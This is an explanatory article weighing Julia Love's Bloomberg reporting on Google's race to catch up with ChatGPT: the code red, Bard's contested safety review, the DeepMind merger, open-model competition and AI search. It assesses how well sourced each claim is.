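# Julia Love's Bloomberg reporting on Google, DeepMind and the AI race

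## Julia Love's beat and Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022 to March 2023

Julia Love has covered Google for Bloomberg News since July 2022. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT less than five months later, on November 30. Google's leaders treated the release as an emergency, and much of Love's reporting since then, often with her colleague Davey Alba, has followed their response.

An old worry in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, is that companies racing each other will release systems before checking them properly. Evidence of whether this happens has to come from inside the companies, which seldom publish it. Love's reporting draws on employees and internal material to document how competition changed decisions at Google, one of the largest AI developers.

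*Bloomberg hires two reporters for Big Tech team* (Roush, 2022) contains the memo in which Sarah Frier, the team's leader, introduced Love to the newsroom. Love, a Californian from a family of journalists, first worked in Silicon Valley as a bilingual first-grade teacher in San Jose. She wrote for the Chronicle of Higher Education and the San Jose Mercury News, then covered Apple and Google for Reuters. Reuters later sent her to Mexico City, where her reporting included drug cartels' abuse of cell towers. She studied antitrust and internet governance on a Knight-Bagehot fellowship, a Columbia University program for business journalists, then covered labor for Reuters for a year before Bloomberg hired her.

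### How to weigh the stories

Most of what Love reports about the inside of Google comes from people she does not name. In the main story of this period, *Google's Plan to Catch ChatGPT Is to Stuff AI Into Everything* (Love and Alba, 2023), many current and former employees asked for anonymity because they had no permission to speak publicly. Readers can check how many unnamed sources a story has and what put them in a position to know, though not who they are. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* asks reporters to explain how a source knows something, for example by writing "a person who read the board meeting minutes" instead of "a source". It adds that in most newsrooms an editor must know the source's identity, and it warns against anonymous insults, since the target cannot tell who is speaking or why. *From 538* (2020), which reposts tips for readers from the news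 site FiveThirtyEight, recommends giving more trust to specific claims than to vague ones, and less to predictions that nobody can verify. It also says that a fuzzy denial from the company often means the story is right.

Bloomberg has had its own strict rules on sourcing. In a memo reproduced in Gawker's *Bloomberg Boss Lectures Businessweek Newbies*, Matthew Winkler, then the head of Bloomberg's newsroom, told the staff of the newly acquired BusinessWeek to state how many sources they had and how those sources knew, and complained about words like "insider" and "veteran". According to another old memo, which Talking Biz News published, the house style guide banned direct anonymous quotes and required reporters to paraphrase. Love and Alba's March 2023 story contains several such quotes, most of them unflattering to Google. Perhaps the rule had loosened by then, or the magazine had more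 leeway. The quotes deserve the least weight of anything in the story, because one employee's sharp remark doesn't show how many others would agree.

Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg's work, lists fifteen of Love's stories from September 2022 to July 2024. She shares the byline on eleven, six of them with Alba. Other outlets often change the headlines. The January 2023 story that NDTV lists as "Google Staff Anxiety Runs High After 12,000 Colleagues Cut" ran in The National (2023) under a different title. The print version of the March story also has its own headline, and a digital newsstand's listing for it, *Google's ChatGPT Response?*, names only Brustein (2023), while the NDTV list credits Love and Alba.

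### Google before ChatGPT

In 2022 Google had two AI research groups, its in-house team Google Brain and the London laboratory DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept the two separate until they merged in April 2023. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, a design that helps a model find the most important parts of its data. Transformers are the basis of large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The "T" in ChatGPT stands for "transformer". Love and Alba cite an analysis by the research company Zeta Alpha in which Google dominated the 100 most cited AI papers from 2020 to 2022.

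Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, but only a small number of people could use it. It became briefly famous in the summer of 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine wrongly claimed that it was sentient. At a staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether holding LaMDA back had been a "missed opportunity", according to Entrepreneur, which cited a CNBC report. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that wrong information carried far more "reputational risk" for Google than for a startup, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Search increased that risk because a chatbot's single answer seems to come from Google itself, whereas a list of links leaves responsibility with the websites.

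Google also had a commercial reason to hold back. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and Grant and Metz of The New York Times explained in December 2022 that chatbots threatened this business because people who get a complete answer have little reason to click on an ad. According to *Google AI in search* (2023), The Wall Street Journal later reported that fears for the ad business and the company's reputation had kept executives from releasing a chatbot that two Google researchers had built more than two years earlier.

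Google co-founder Sergey Brin has since largely accepted this account. In a December 2025 talk at Stanford's engineering school, he said that Google had underinvested after the transformer paper (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things" (quoted in Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*).

Before ChatGPT, Google had both safety and commercial reasons to delay releasing a chatbot, so its restraint is weak evidence of how much its leaders cared about safety for its own sake. After ChatGPT came out, chatbots were still as prone to error and bias, but Google could now lose its search business by waiting.

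### The code red and the January layoffs

The New York Times, not Bloomberg, first reported the "code red", the internal alarm that Google's leaders declared in December 2022. Grant and Metz based their report on a memo and an audio recording. They reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had upended the work of numerous groups, and that the company had moved teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products in time for a conference in May. Some of the Trust and Safety staff may have been moved to make those products safer, but this is unclear from the report.

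A second Times report, which the Deccan Herald republished in January, drew on a slide presentation. According to the slides, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search demonstration. They set a lower standard for other products, for which Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. A written plan is better evidence than an employee's impression, but the slides do not show that the standard was higher before the code red.

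Love's own coverage of the period begins with job cuts. On January 20, Love, Alba and Bergen (2023) reported in *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* that the company would eliminate more than 6% of its workforce. Digital advertising had slowed, and quarterly profit had fallen 27% to $13.9 billion. TCI, an investment fund, had complained in an open letter that Alphabet had too many employees and paid them too much, after headcount had grown by 20% a year since 2017. In the email announcing the cuts, Pichai took responsibility for them and wrote of a "substantial opportunity" in AI.

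Some employees learned the news when they could no longer get into their corporate accounts. With no central list of who had gone, those who remained messaged colleagues on Google Chat to see whether the messages went through. According to the same story, as carried by The National, the company's AI teams "appeared to escape mostly unscathed", while Area 120, an in-house incubator for new ideas, lost nearly everyone except its managing partner and the workers on three projects. The story cites two people with knowledge of the matter for the Area 120 claim but gives no source or number for the claim about the AI teams.

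Three days later, *Google CEO stands by his decision to lay off 12,000 workers* (Coniam and Love, 2023) described a staff meeting, based on remarks Bloomberg had reviewed. Pichai told employees that the process had been "far from random" and that waiting would have made the problem much worse. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, said the company had acted early to "create the capacity to invest for long-term growth".

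Alphabet's executives said the layoffs would free money for their priorities, and AI was the one Pichai singled out. But it would be a stretch to say that ChatGPT caused the layoffs, because other technology companies were also cutting jobs and investors had been pressing Alphabet since before the chatbot's success.

### "Stuff AI Into Everything"

Google announced its answer to ChatGPT, a chatbot named Bard, on February 6. Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI the month before. Bard was not yet open to the public on March 3, when Mollman (2023) reported in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that Bard's head had to reassure skeptical Google employees that it was a "collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Love and Alba's long story on the mood inside the company appeared the following week.

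Love and Alba's main news was that the code red came with a directive that every Google product with more than a billion users must incorporate generative AI (software that produces text, images or video) within months. Dozens of planned additions had already followed. One early example was a YouTube feature that would let video creators swap outfits virtually. Current and former employees expected at least some performance reviews to depend on how well people worked generative AI into their products.

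This reminded several Google alumni of Google+, a social network meant to compete with Facebook. In 2011 Page, then chief executive, ordered the company to build social features into everything in support of Google+, and Google tied employee bonuses to its success. Few people used it, and in 2018 Google said it would close the consumer version. "It ended quite poorly," a former executive told Love and Alba. They noted that the comparison is imperfect, since Google had never led in social networking and nobody disputed its expertise in AI.

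A Google spokesperson rejected the comparison, saying that the AI push consisted largely of encouraging staff to try the company's AI tools internally and that only people on relevant projects were spending extra time on AI. This reply is specific and deserves some weight, but it addresses how many employees were involved and, as published, does not deny that the billion-user directive existed. The only source for the directive is one "person with knowledge of the matter", which is thin for the most important claim in the story, though the public announcements and the Times's slides are both consistent with it.

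Later reporting suggests that both sides were describing the same thing. A Bloomberg Businessweek feature, reproduced on Administrata, cited a former employee who said that soon after ChatGPT's release Google had moved more than 1,000 engineers to generative AI, with only vague instructions. That was about a fifth of the search engineering team but only about half a percent of Google's workforce of just under 200,000, so most employees had not changed jobs.

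The story lost much of this nuance as other sites repeated it. The technology site Ars Technica based an article on the comparison with Google+. Slashdot's *Google Dusts Off the Failed Google+ Playbook To Fight ChatGPT* passed the story on and credited Bloomberg, but it stated as fact that Google had issued the directive, without mentioning the single unnamed source.

The founders' return is better established. Page and Brin had given up their daily roles in 2019. According to the Times report in the Deccan Herald, they came back for several meetings in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation, reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans for chatbot features in search. Love and Alba added that Brin had submitted changes to Bard's code, though these were probably minor. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Brin said submitting code was not "very exciting" and recalled adding himself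 to a list to get access and making a minor change here or there. The founders' involvement lasted. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that Page was helping in more strategic ways.

Employees disagreed about whether any of this would work. One described "an unhealthy combination of abnormally high expectations and great insecurity" around AI projects. Another said the company was trying ideas at random and still doing far too little to compete. Members of some teams already working on generative AI were pleased because they hoped to ship products at last instead of remaining "some research thing". Amin Ahmad, a former Google AI researcher who co-founded the search startup Vectara and spoke on the record, thought it was wrong to call Google a sleeping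 giant, because it had been putting this kind of technology into its core products years before the rest of the industry.

Ahmad had nonetheless left, and so had many others. Love and Alba counted dozens of AI researchers who had gone to OpenAI or to smaller companies such as Anthropic, Character.AI and Adept. All but one of the researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left, some of them tired of working in a large, slow company. Keval Desai, an investor who used to work at Google, compared the company to Xerox PARC, the laboratory that laid much of the groundwork for personal computing, only for Apple and Microsoft to make the money. Google's caution added to the risk of a similar outcome, because researchers who could not release their work there could release it somewhere else.

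The story gives less detail about how the rush affected safety. Love and Alba wrote that the code red seemed to have upset how Google weighed risk against reward, relying on an outside critic, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender doubted that Google or its rivals could steer their products away from even the worst examples of bias. The spokesperson replied that Google was still cautious and that its 2018 AI principles governed the work. None of the employees in the story describes how anyone applied those principles to a product under deadline. Love and Alba covered that six weeks later, in their report on Bard's safety review.

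## The April 2023 report on Bard's safety review

Davey Alba and Julia Love published their report on Bard's safety review on April 19, 2023, four weeks after Google opened the chatbot to the public. Their evidence came from 18 current and former Google workers and internal documents. They concluded that Google was giving people low-quality information in its race to keep up with competitors and had made its ethical commitments a lower priority. Insurance Journal reprinted the full text as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

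The April story is better sourced than the pair's March story, which relied on a single unnamed person for its most important claim, but the support still varies a lot from claim to claim. More than a dozen people back one claim, two employees back another, and the most disputed one comes from "people familiar with the matter". SiliconANGLE's same-day summary, *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023), described the sources as a group of employees working on Bard. Alba and Love did not describe them that way, and at least two of the former employees they quote by name had left Google before Bard existed.

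### From the code red to the launch

Bard's reviewers belonged to the responsible innovation group, which checked products against Google's AI principles. Its head, Jen Gennai, had helped write those principles and set up the team the year they were published, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In December 2022, after Google's leaders declared the code red, Gennai called a meeting and told the group some compromises might be necessary to release products faster.

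Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. In some, such as child safety, engineers would still have to reach 100%. But Gennai suggested that a lower score might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias: "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Alba and Love quote these remarks directly but do not say whether they relied on a recording, notes or somebody's memory of the meeting. Gennai did not dispute the remarks in her published reply.

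It's hard to know how alarming the numbers are, because Google has not disclosed how it calculates the scores. A score of 80 could mean that one in five answers to test questions showed bias, which would be a terrible result for a product meant for millions of people. It could also mean that a team had completed 80% of a checklist. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a checklist-like questionnaire that rates how far product teams have adopted good practices, but nothing connects it to the launch scores. The fairness threshold before December and Bard's own score are not public either. The remarks do establish that the head of the review team told her reviewers to expect a lower bar for bias, and that speed was the reason.

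According to the same update, Google had kept its image generator Imagen from the public earlier in 2022, partly because of similar problems. Internal assessments had found stereotypes in its pictures, including a bias toward people with lighter skin. The change in December was therefore probably real, whatever the percentages measured.

Employees also told Alba and Love that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment". This is the employees' interpretation, and no document in the story confirms it. Google did use the word when it launched Bard.

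Google's advertisement for Bard in February contained a wrong answer. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, later called this "an innocent mistake", according to Quartz. That month an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note. Many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong, but many others may have had no opinion about the launch.

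Shortly before releasing Bard, Google asked employees to test it. Alba and Love saw screenshots of the discussion that followed. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another found it "cringe-worthy". An employee who had asked how to land a plane wrote that Bard regularly gave advice that would end in a crash. Another wrote that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

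These screenshots are the best evidence in the report. They show that Google had specific, written warnings about dangerous advice before the public could use Bard, but not how often Bard gave such advice or whether engineers fixed the problem in time. Companies run tests like this to find failures, so one would expect some bad answers even from a careful developer's product. How Google handled the results matters more, but the evidence for that is less direct.

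In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Gennai overruled it. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

### What Gennai did with the evaluation

The New York Times had reported on the same evaluation about two weeks before Bloomberg, drawing on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Its article, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, gives more detail. Two reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai then edited the document to remove the recommendation and play down the severity of the risks.

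Gennai gave each news organization a slightly different answer. She told the Times in an email that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with disclaimers, stronger guardrails and more pre-training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from massive amounts of data.

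The two sides agree that the reviewers raised serious concerns, that Gennai altered their evaluation before it went to her superiors, and that Google launched Bard anyway. In her published replies, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation but argues that it did not belong in the document.

The two accounts conflict over whether she made the risks look smaller. Both could still be right, since she could have added new risks while rating the existing ones as less serious. Comparing the two versions of the evaluation would settle this, but neither news organization published them.

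The accounts also leave open whether the senior leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they knew, they accepted the risk despite the objection, as executives are entitled to do. If they didn't, they worked from a longer list of risks without knowing what the people who had studied those risks concluded. For anyone interested in whether internal safety review can restrain a company, this question matters more than whether "overruled" is the right word.

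Google's description of its procedures supports part of Gennai's defense. Google said difficult cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, so sending a contested product there would have been normal. Gennai did not name the group that approved Bard, but her description of it matches the council.

The procedures are less consistent with her point about reviewers. Under the 2022 update, reviewers' job includes giving "launch guidance", which could be approval, approval with recommendations or a call for more extensive rework. Google had also reviewed experimental products before ChatGPT. AI Test Kitchen, a site where outsiders could try experimental applications, went through multiple reviews. LaMDA, Google's earlier chatbot, went through eleven, and the council considered it twice in 2022, choosing further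 testing and guardrails over a faster release.

By the time Bard came up for review, the council had received different instructions. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff about a meeting at which Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council's executives that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In Gennai's retelling, the message was "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. If this was the group that approved Bard, it did so knowing what Pichai wanted.

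A former high-level employee repeated the accusation after February 2024, alleging in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* that the reviewers had called the product unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses. Google replied that these were old claims reflecting one former employee's view. The source is anonymous and may have already spoken to the Times or Bloomberg, so the interview may not add a new witness.

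### How much power reviewers had

Two employees told Alba and Love that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and work in sensitive areas such as biometrics, identity features or children. The workers also said that staff responsible for safety and ethics had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them.

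Google's wording from before the story is consistent with the first charge. In the 2022 update, the teams behind Search, YouTube and other flagship products "requested" reviews, and Google "encouraged" employees to take part. The *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) is much firmer. It states that Google reviews all generative AI projects, and puts the year's total at more than 500 reviews, over twice the number for 2022. Perhaps Google made the reviews compulsory during 2023, or perhaps the two employees were describing products in general and generative AI was already an exception.

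Bard was reviewed, but the reviewers had no power to stop the launch and their manager could rewrite their findings. Making reviews compulsory would not have changed the outcome in March. It would be more useful to know how often reviews delayed a product or kept it from the public than how many were completed.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business described further weaknesses. Product teams could refuse to run tests that reviewers asked for. Requests came in through an online form called CHAOS (Case Assessment and Operation Sync), with no alerts and usually no deadline, and some of the people who handled them had no technical background. The source also said the risk assessment had shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt Google's business. The account is detailed enough to be plausible, but it comes from one person with an evident grievance, and Google called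 it inaccurate.

Google also publicly committed in the 2023 update to reporting the limitations and risks of its generative AI systems. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a key safety report. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

### The ethical AI team

More than a dozen current and former employees traced the weakness of ethics work at Google to events well before ChatGPT. In 2015, Google Photos labeled images of a Black software developer and a friend as "gorillas". Three years later, the company said it had removed all results for searches such as "gorilla" and "monkey" instead of fixing the underlying technology.

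Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* recounts that Google created an ethical AI research team in 2017, recruiting people from underrepresented communities and varied fields. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the team. Gebru was best known for showing that facial recognition worked better on white people than on Black people.

Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper about the risk that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Google's executives wanted her to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's researchers from it. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru said that Google had fired her by email, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Mitchell left in February 2021. Google accused her of violating its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account,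 according to the Times. Samy Bengio, who had overseen their work, and several other researchers later went to competitors.

Google put the team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, who promised to double its size. Some employees saw little improvement. One told Alba and Love that managers had routinely discouraged them from working on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this had hurt their performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later worked at an institute that Gebru founded, said the job was uncomfortable because "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready".

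The responsible AI team lost at least three members in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. It's difficult to say how much this weakened the team without knowing its size.

Croak's research team and Gennai's review group were separate, although the April report often refers to ethics staff as a whole. The treatment of Gebru and Mitchell is therefore indirect evidence about Bard. People elsewhere in the company may well have concluded from it that objecting was risky, and some who stayed told Alba and Love they no longer knew how to do the work without endangering their jobs. But none of this shows why Gennai changed the evaluation.

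### El-Mhamdi's paper

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, left Google in February 2023 over what he called its refusal to engage with ethical AI issues head-on. He told Alba and Love that he had co-written a paper showing it was mathematically impossible for the models underlying such products to be large, robust and privacy-preserving at once.

The paper's own argument is a little more careful. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that the most accurate models memorize huge amounts of text, much of it written by ordinary internet users. Some of that text is private, and some comes from fake accounts whose owners may want to plant harmful material. A secure model would have to protect the private text and resist the influence of the fake accounts.

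Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment combines changes computed from many people's data, which is close to estimating an average. Statisticians have studied for two decades how well anyone can estimate an average while hiding each person's contribution and limiting the influence of liars. The highest accuracy they can reach falls as the number of parameters grows and as honest people's data differ more from one another.

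In a simple case from the paper, one person contributes *m* samples to a model with *d* parameters, and σ measures how much the samples vary in each dimension. The average of that person's samples will typically miss the true value by about σ√(*d*/*m*). Large models have billions of parameters and most people write comparatively little, so this error is very large. Honest users therefore look very different from each other, which makes a malicious one hard to spot.

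El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this a "compelling case" against highly accurate models with strong security guarantees. Their argument relies partly on an unproven judgment that training a large model securely is very unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely. The paper deals with privacy and tampering, so it has little bearing on Bard's advice about planes and scuba diving. It is more relevant to the remedies Google offered, because the researchers argue that fixes applied on top of a model, such as hard-coded rules and further training, fall far short of a guarantee. They call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

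Accounts of how Google treated the paper differ. According to Alba and Love, the company questioned El-Mhamdi's use of his Google affiliation, and he volunteered to drop it instead of defending the work through an internal process. The Times reported that Google refused to let him publish in January 2022, that its reviewers demanded substantial changes, and that he released the paper through École Polytechnique, the French university where he also worked. He resigned, citing "research censorship" among other reasons. The published version lists no Google affiliation for him, which is consistent with both accounts.

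### Google's answer and the employees who disagreed

Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company continued to invest in the teams that applied its principles. Unlike Gennai's statement, his reply doesn't address any particular event. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. By that account, the reviewers influenced the launch, though they failed to prevent it.

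Some employees told Alba and Love that Google's safety checks on its new products were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted the public to have new technology as early as possible, since feedback would improve it faster. One former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers could have such trouble getting access to the company's best models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" coming from the pressure.

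These views deserve about as much weight as the critics' general complaints. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said "AI ethics has taken a back seat," but Alba and Love do not suggest that she had seen Bard's review. Mitchell, who described ethics staff as unsupported, had left Google two years earlier. And even if Bard was safer than its rivals, as claimed, it might still not have been safe enough to release, which is what the reviewers had to judge.

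Microsoft faced the same pressure. According to the Times, ethicists and other employees there had warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The company released it in February. In March, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that worrying at that moment about things that could be fixed later would be an "absolutely fatal error". The same month, Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its ethics teams, though it said hundreds of employees still worked on the subject. Microsoft's similar conduct makes it harder to blame Bard's launch on Gennai or on Google's culture alone.

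WIRED's 2025 reconstruction of the period, "Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI", drew on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Hsiao, the executive in charge, told the magazine that Google had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", as Quartz reported. According to Android Authority, her team had 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, and early prototypes of Bard produced "comically bad" racial stereotypes. These details support Alba and Love's account of the haste, and the stereotypes are an example of the bias that the fairness score was supposed to catch. The details do not show whether the leaders who approved the launch knew that the reviewers had advised against it.

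## The DeepMind merger, Gemini and AI in search, 2023 to 2025

On April 20, 2023, the day after Bloomberg's report on Bard's safety review, Sundar Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Pichai's stated reason was that he expected a single team backed by Google's computing resources to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

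Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams. James Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, which kept its work on privacy, health, quantum computing and responsible AI. Responsible AI research therefore stayed outside the unit that would build Google's most capable models.

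DeepMind had prized its independence, but the merger tied it much more closely to Google's business. It was famous for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People inside Google typically saw it as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. Alphabet had already started to pull it closer. In February 2023 the company said it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact.

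In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff, Hassabis (2023) called for "greater speed", simpler decision-making and close collaboration with Google's product divisions. He also promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but gave no details of how the new unit would review its models. Hassabis gained influence, since he now ran the team that had invented the transformer as well as his own.

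By September 2024 the lab was working with Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses. According to NDTV's summary of a story by Love, Alba and Curtis Heinzl, executives said this could bring products to market faster, and investors were pressing Alphabet to show that its AI spending could produce new business. Jain writes in *Google's AI Innovation Bet* that Google presented more than 75 customer stories at an online event. But the executives were promoting their own arrangement, and the number of customer stories doesn't show that products reached customers sooner.

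### The "no secret sauce" memo

On May 4, two weeks after the merger, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo whose author doubted that Google's resources gave it a lasting advantage. Someone had shared the memo on a public Discord server. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, verified the text but attributed it only to a Google researcher. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

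*'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, who had posted the memo on an internal system in early April. Employees had since shared it thousands of times, according to one person familiar with the matter. As with the internal complaint about Bard, wide circulation doesn't show how many employees agreed.

Sernau argued that Google had been watching OpenAI while a third group, the open-source community, was "quietly eating our lunch". Meta had released a large language model called LLaMA to approved researchers in late February, and about a week later it leaked to the public. It was smaller than Google's and OpenAI's models, which made it easier for outsiders to work with. Sernau thought independent researchers were improving such models so quickly and cheaply that the results rivaled the big companies' products.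 In his view, customers would not pay for Google's models if they could get others of similar quality for free. He wanted Google to learn from the outsiders and move to smaller models it could improve faster.

Google's spokesperson did not comment on the memo's content. Pichai had said on a recent earnings call that a decade of investment had positioned the company well.

In 2023 Sernau was too optimistic about open models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares models on a composite of four tests, scaled so that the best result of each period is 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, scored 39.9. The gap then narrowed, with DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

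Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Both figures may understate the big laboratories' lead because, as Raschka notes, the laboratories could have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

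Sernau was right that open models would stay close behind, but mostly wrong about where they would come from. Several of the main releases on Raschka's list are large models from large companies, such as Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. The leading open models still cost money to use, even when the download is free. Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of that of the leading closed model.

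A lead of three or four months also limits what Google, or any other company, can achieve if it alone holds back a model, because a downloadable model with similar abilities will probably follow soon.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google launched Gemini in December 2023. In February 2024 it suspended the chatbot's ability to generate images of people, which had included racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. In May it added AI Overviews, AI-written summaries shown above the links, to search results across the United States. Within days, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza.

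Google's search team had proposed something similar in 2021, a chatbot on the results page that would answer questions directly. The team's managers rejected it over the same worries about accuracy and advertising that kept Google's other chatbots from the public. This account opens Love and Alba's March 2025 cover story for Bloomberg Businessweek, reproduced in Administrata's *Google Is Searching for an Answer to ChatGPT*. It comes from one former employee with direct knowledge of the conversations, but it fits other reports of Google's caution before ChatGPT.

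The story as a whole has broader support. Love and Alba interviewed 21 current and former search executives and employees, most of them anonymously, and more than two dozen other people in technology and media. Google also gave them interviews with Pichai and with Elizabeth Reid, who had taken over search in March 2024. Former employees have less to lose by talking, but those who left before the AI features came out can't say much about how Google built them.

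One of the best examples in the story is from 2012, when Google was preparing the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that let search answer some questions itself. A former employee said the team had found it more than 95% accurate, but it then gave wrong information in an internal presentation. Executives refused to release it until engineers had improved it, which they did later that year.

AI Overviews faced a more forgiving standard. In a podcast about the cover story, Bloomberg's *Googling in the ChatGPT Era*, the host said that the AI features in search had produced many errors and were still doing so. Love and Alba recalled a story Reid had told them, apparently from her years on Google Maps, in which Sergey Brin urged a team to launch as soon as possible. Reid thought Brin was right, because early feedback from users was worth having even if the product still had problems. An executive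 who holds this view will accept public mistakes that her predecessors would not accept in a meeting, although the comparison with 2012 is imperfect because a database of facts is easier to correct than a language model.

The earlier delay was partly about accuracy, but speed requirements and ordinary bureaucracy also contributed. Search engineers had to keep pages loading quickly, so a team that wanted to add a feature first had to cut loading time elsewhere. One former manager spent months helping dozens of engineers with a project that a vice president had no intention of releasing.

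Commercial pressure on search also predated ChatGPT. In early 2019 Google declared a "Code Yellow" because search might miss its revenue goals for the quarter, and moved engineers to find out why people were making fewer queries. Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote in an email that his side was getting "too involved with ads". He later moved to a job in education, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, took charge of both divisions. Pichai told Love and Alba that users remained the priority and that "commercial information is information, too". The emails and other documents came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and are unusually good evidence. They make it hard to blame the AI race alone for the decline that many users saw in Google's results.

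Employees described panic after ChatGPT appeared. Reid played this down and pointed out that Google had survived Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *The Post-Search Google*, Siegler, a former partner at Google's venture fund, found the comparison odd because Bing was a weak copy of Google, while ChatGPT was changing how people search. Siegler suggested watching what Google did rather than listening to what Reid said. In March 2025 Google began testing AI Mode, a chat-based version of search much like the one its managers had rejected four years earlier.

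Google's managers had worried about an earlier voice assistant because nobody knew where the ads would go. According to Olson (2026), in *Google’s AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out*, Google now plans to put ads inside AI answers, potentially with a chat agent, so that users never have to visit the advertiser's website.

### The websites that lost traffic

Google's search business brought in more than $198 billion in 2024, and Love and Alba found little evidence that ChatGPT was hurting its profits. Many of the websites that Google's answers draw on were doing much worse, and Love and Alba covered them in April 2025 in a story that The Star (2025) carried as *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’*.

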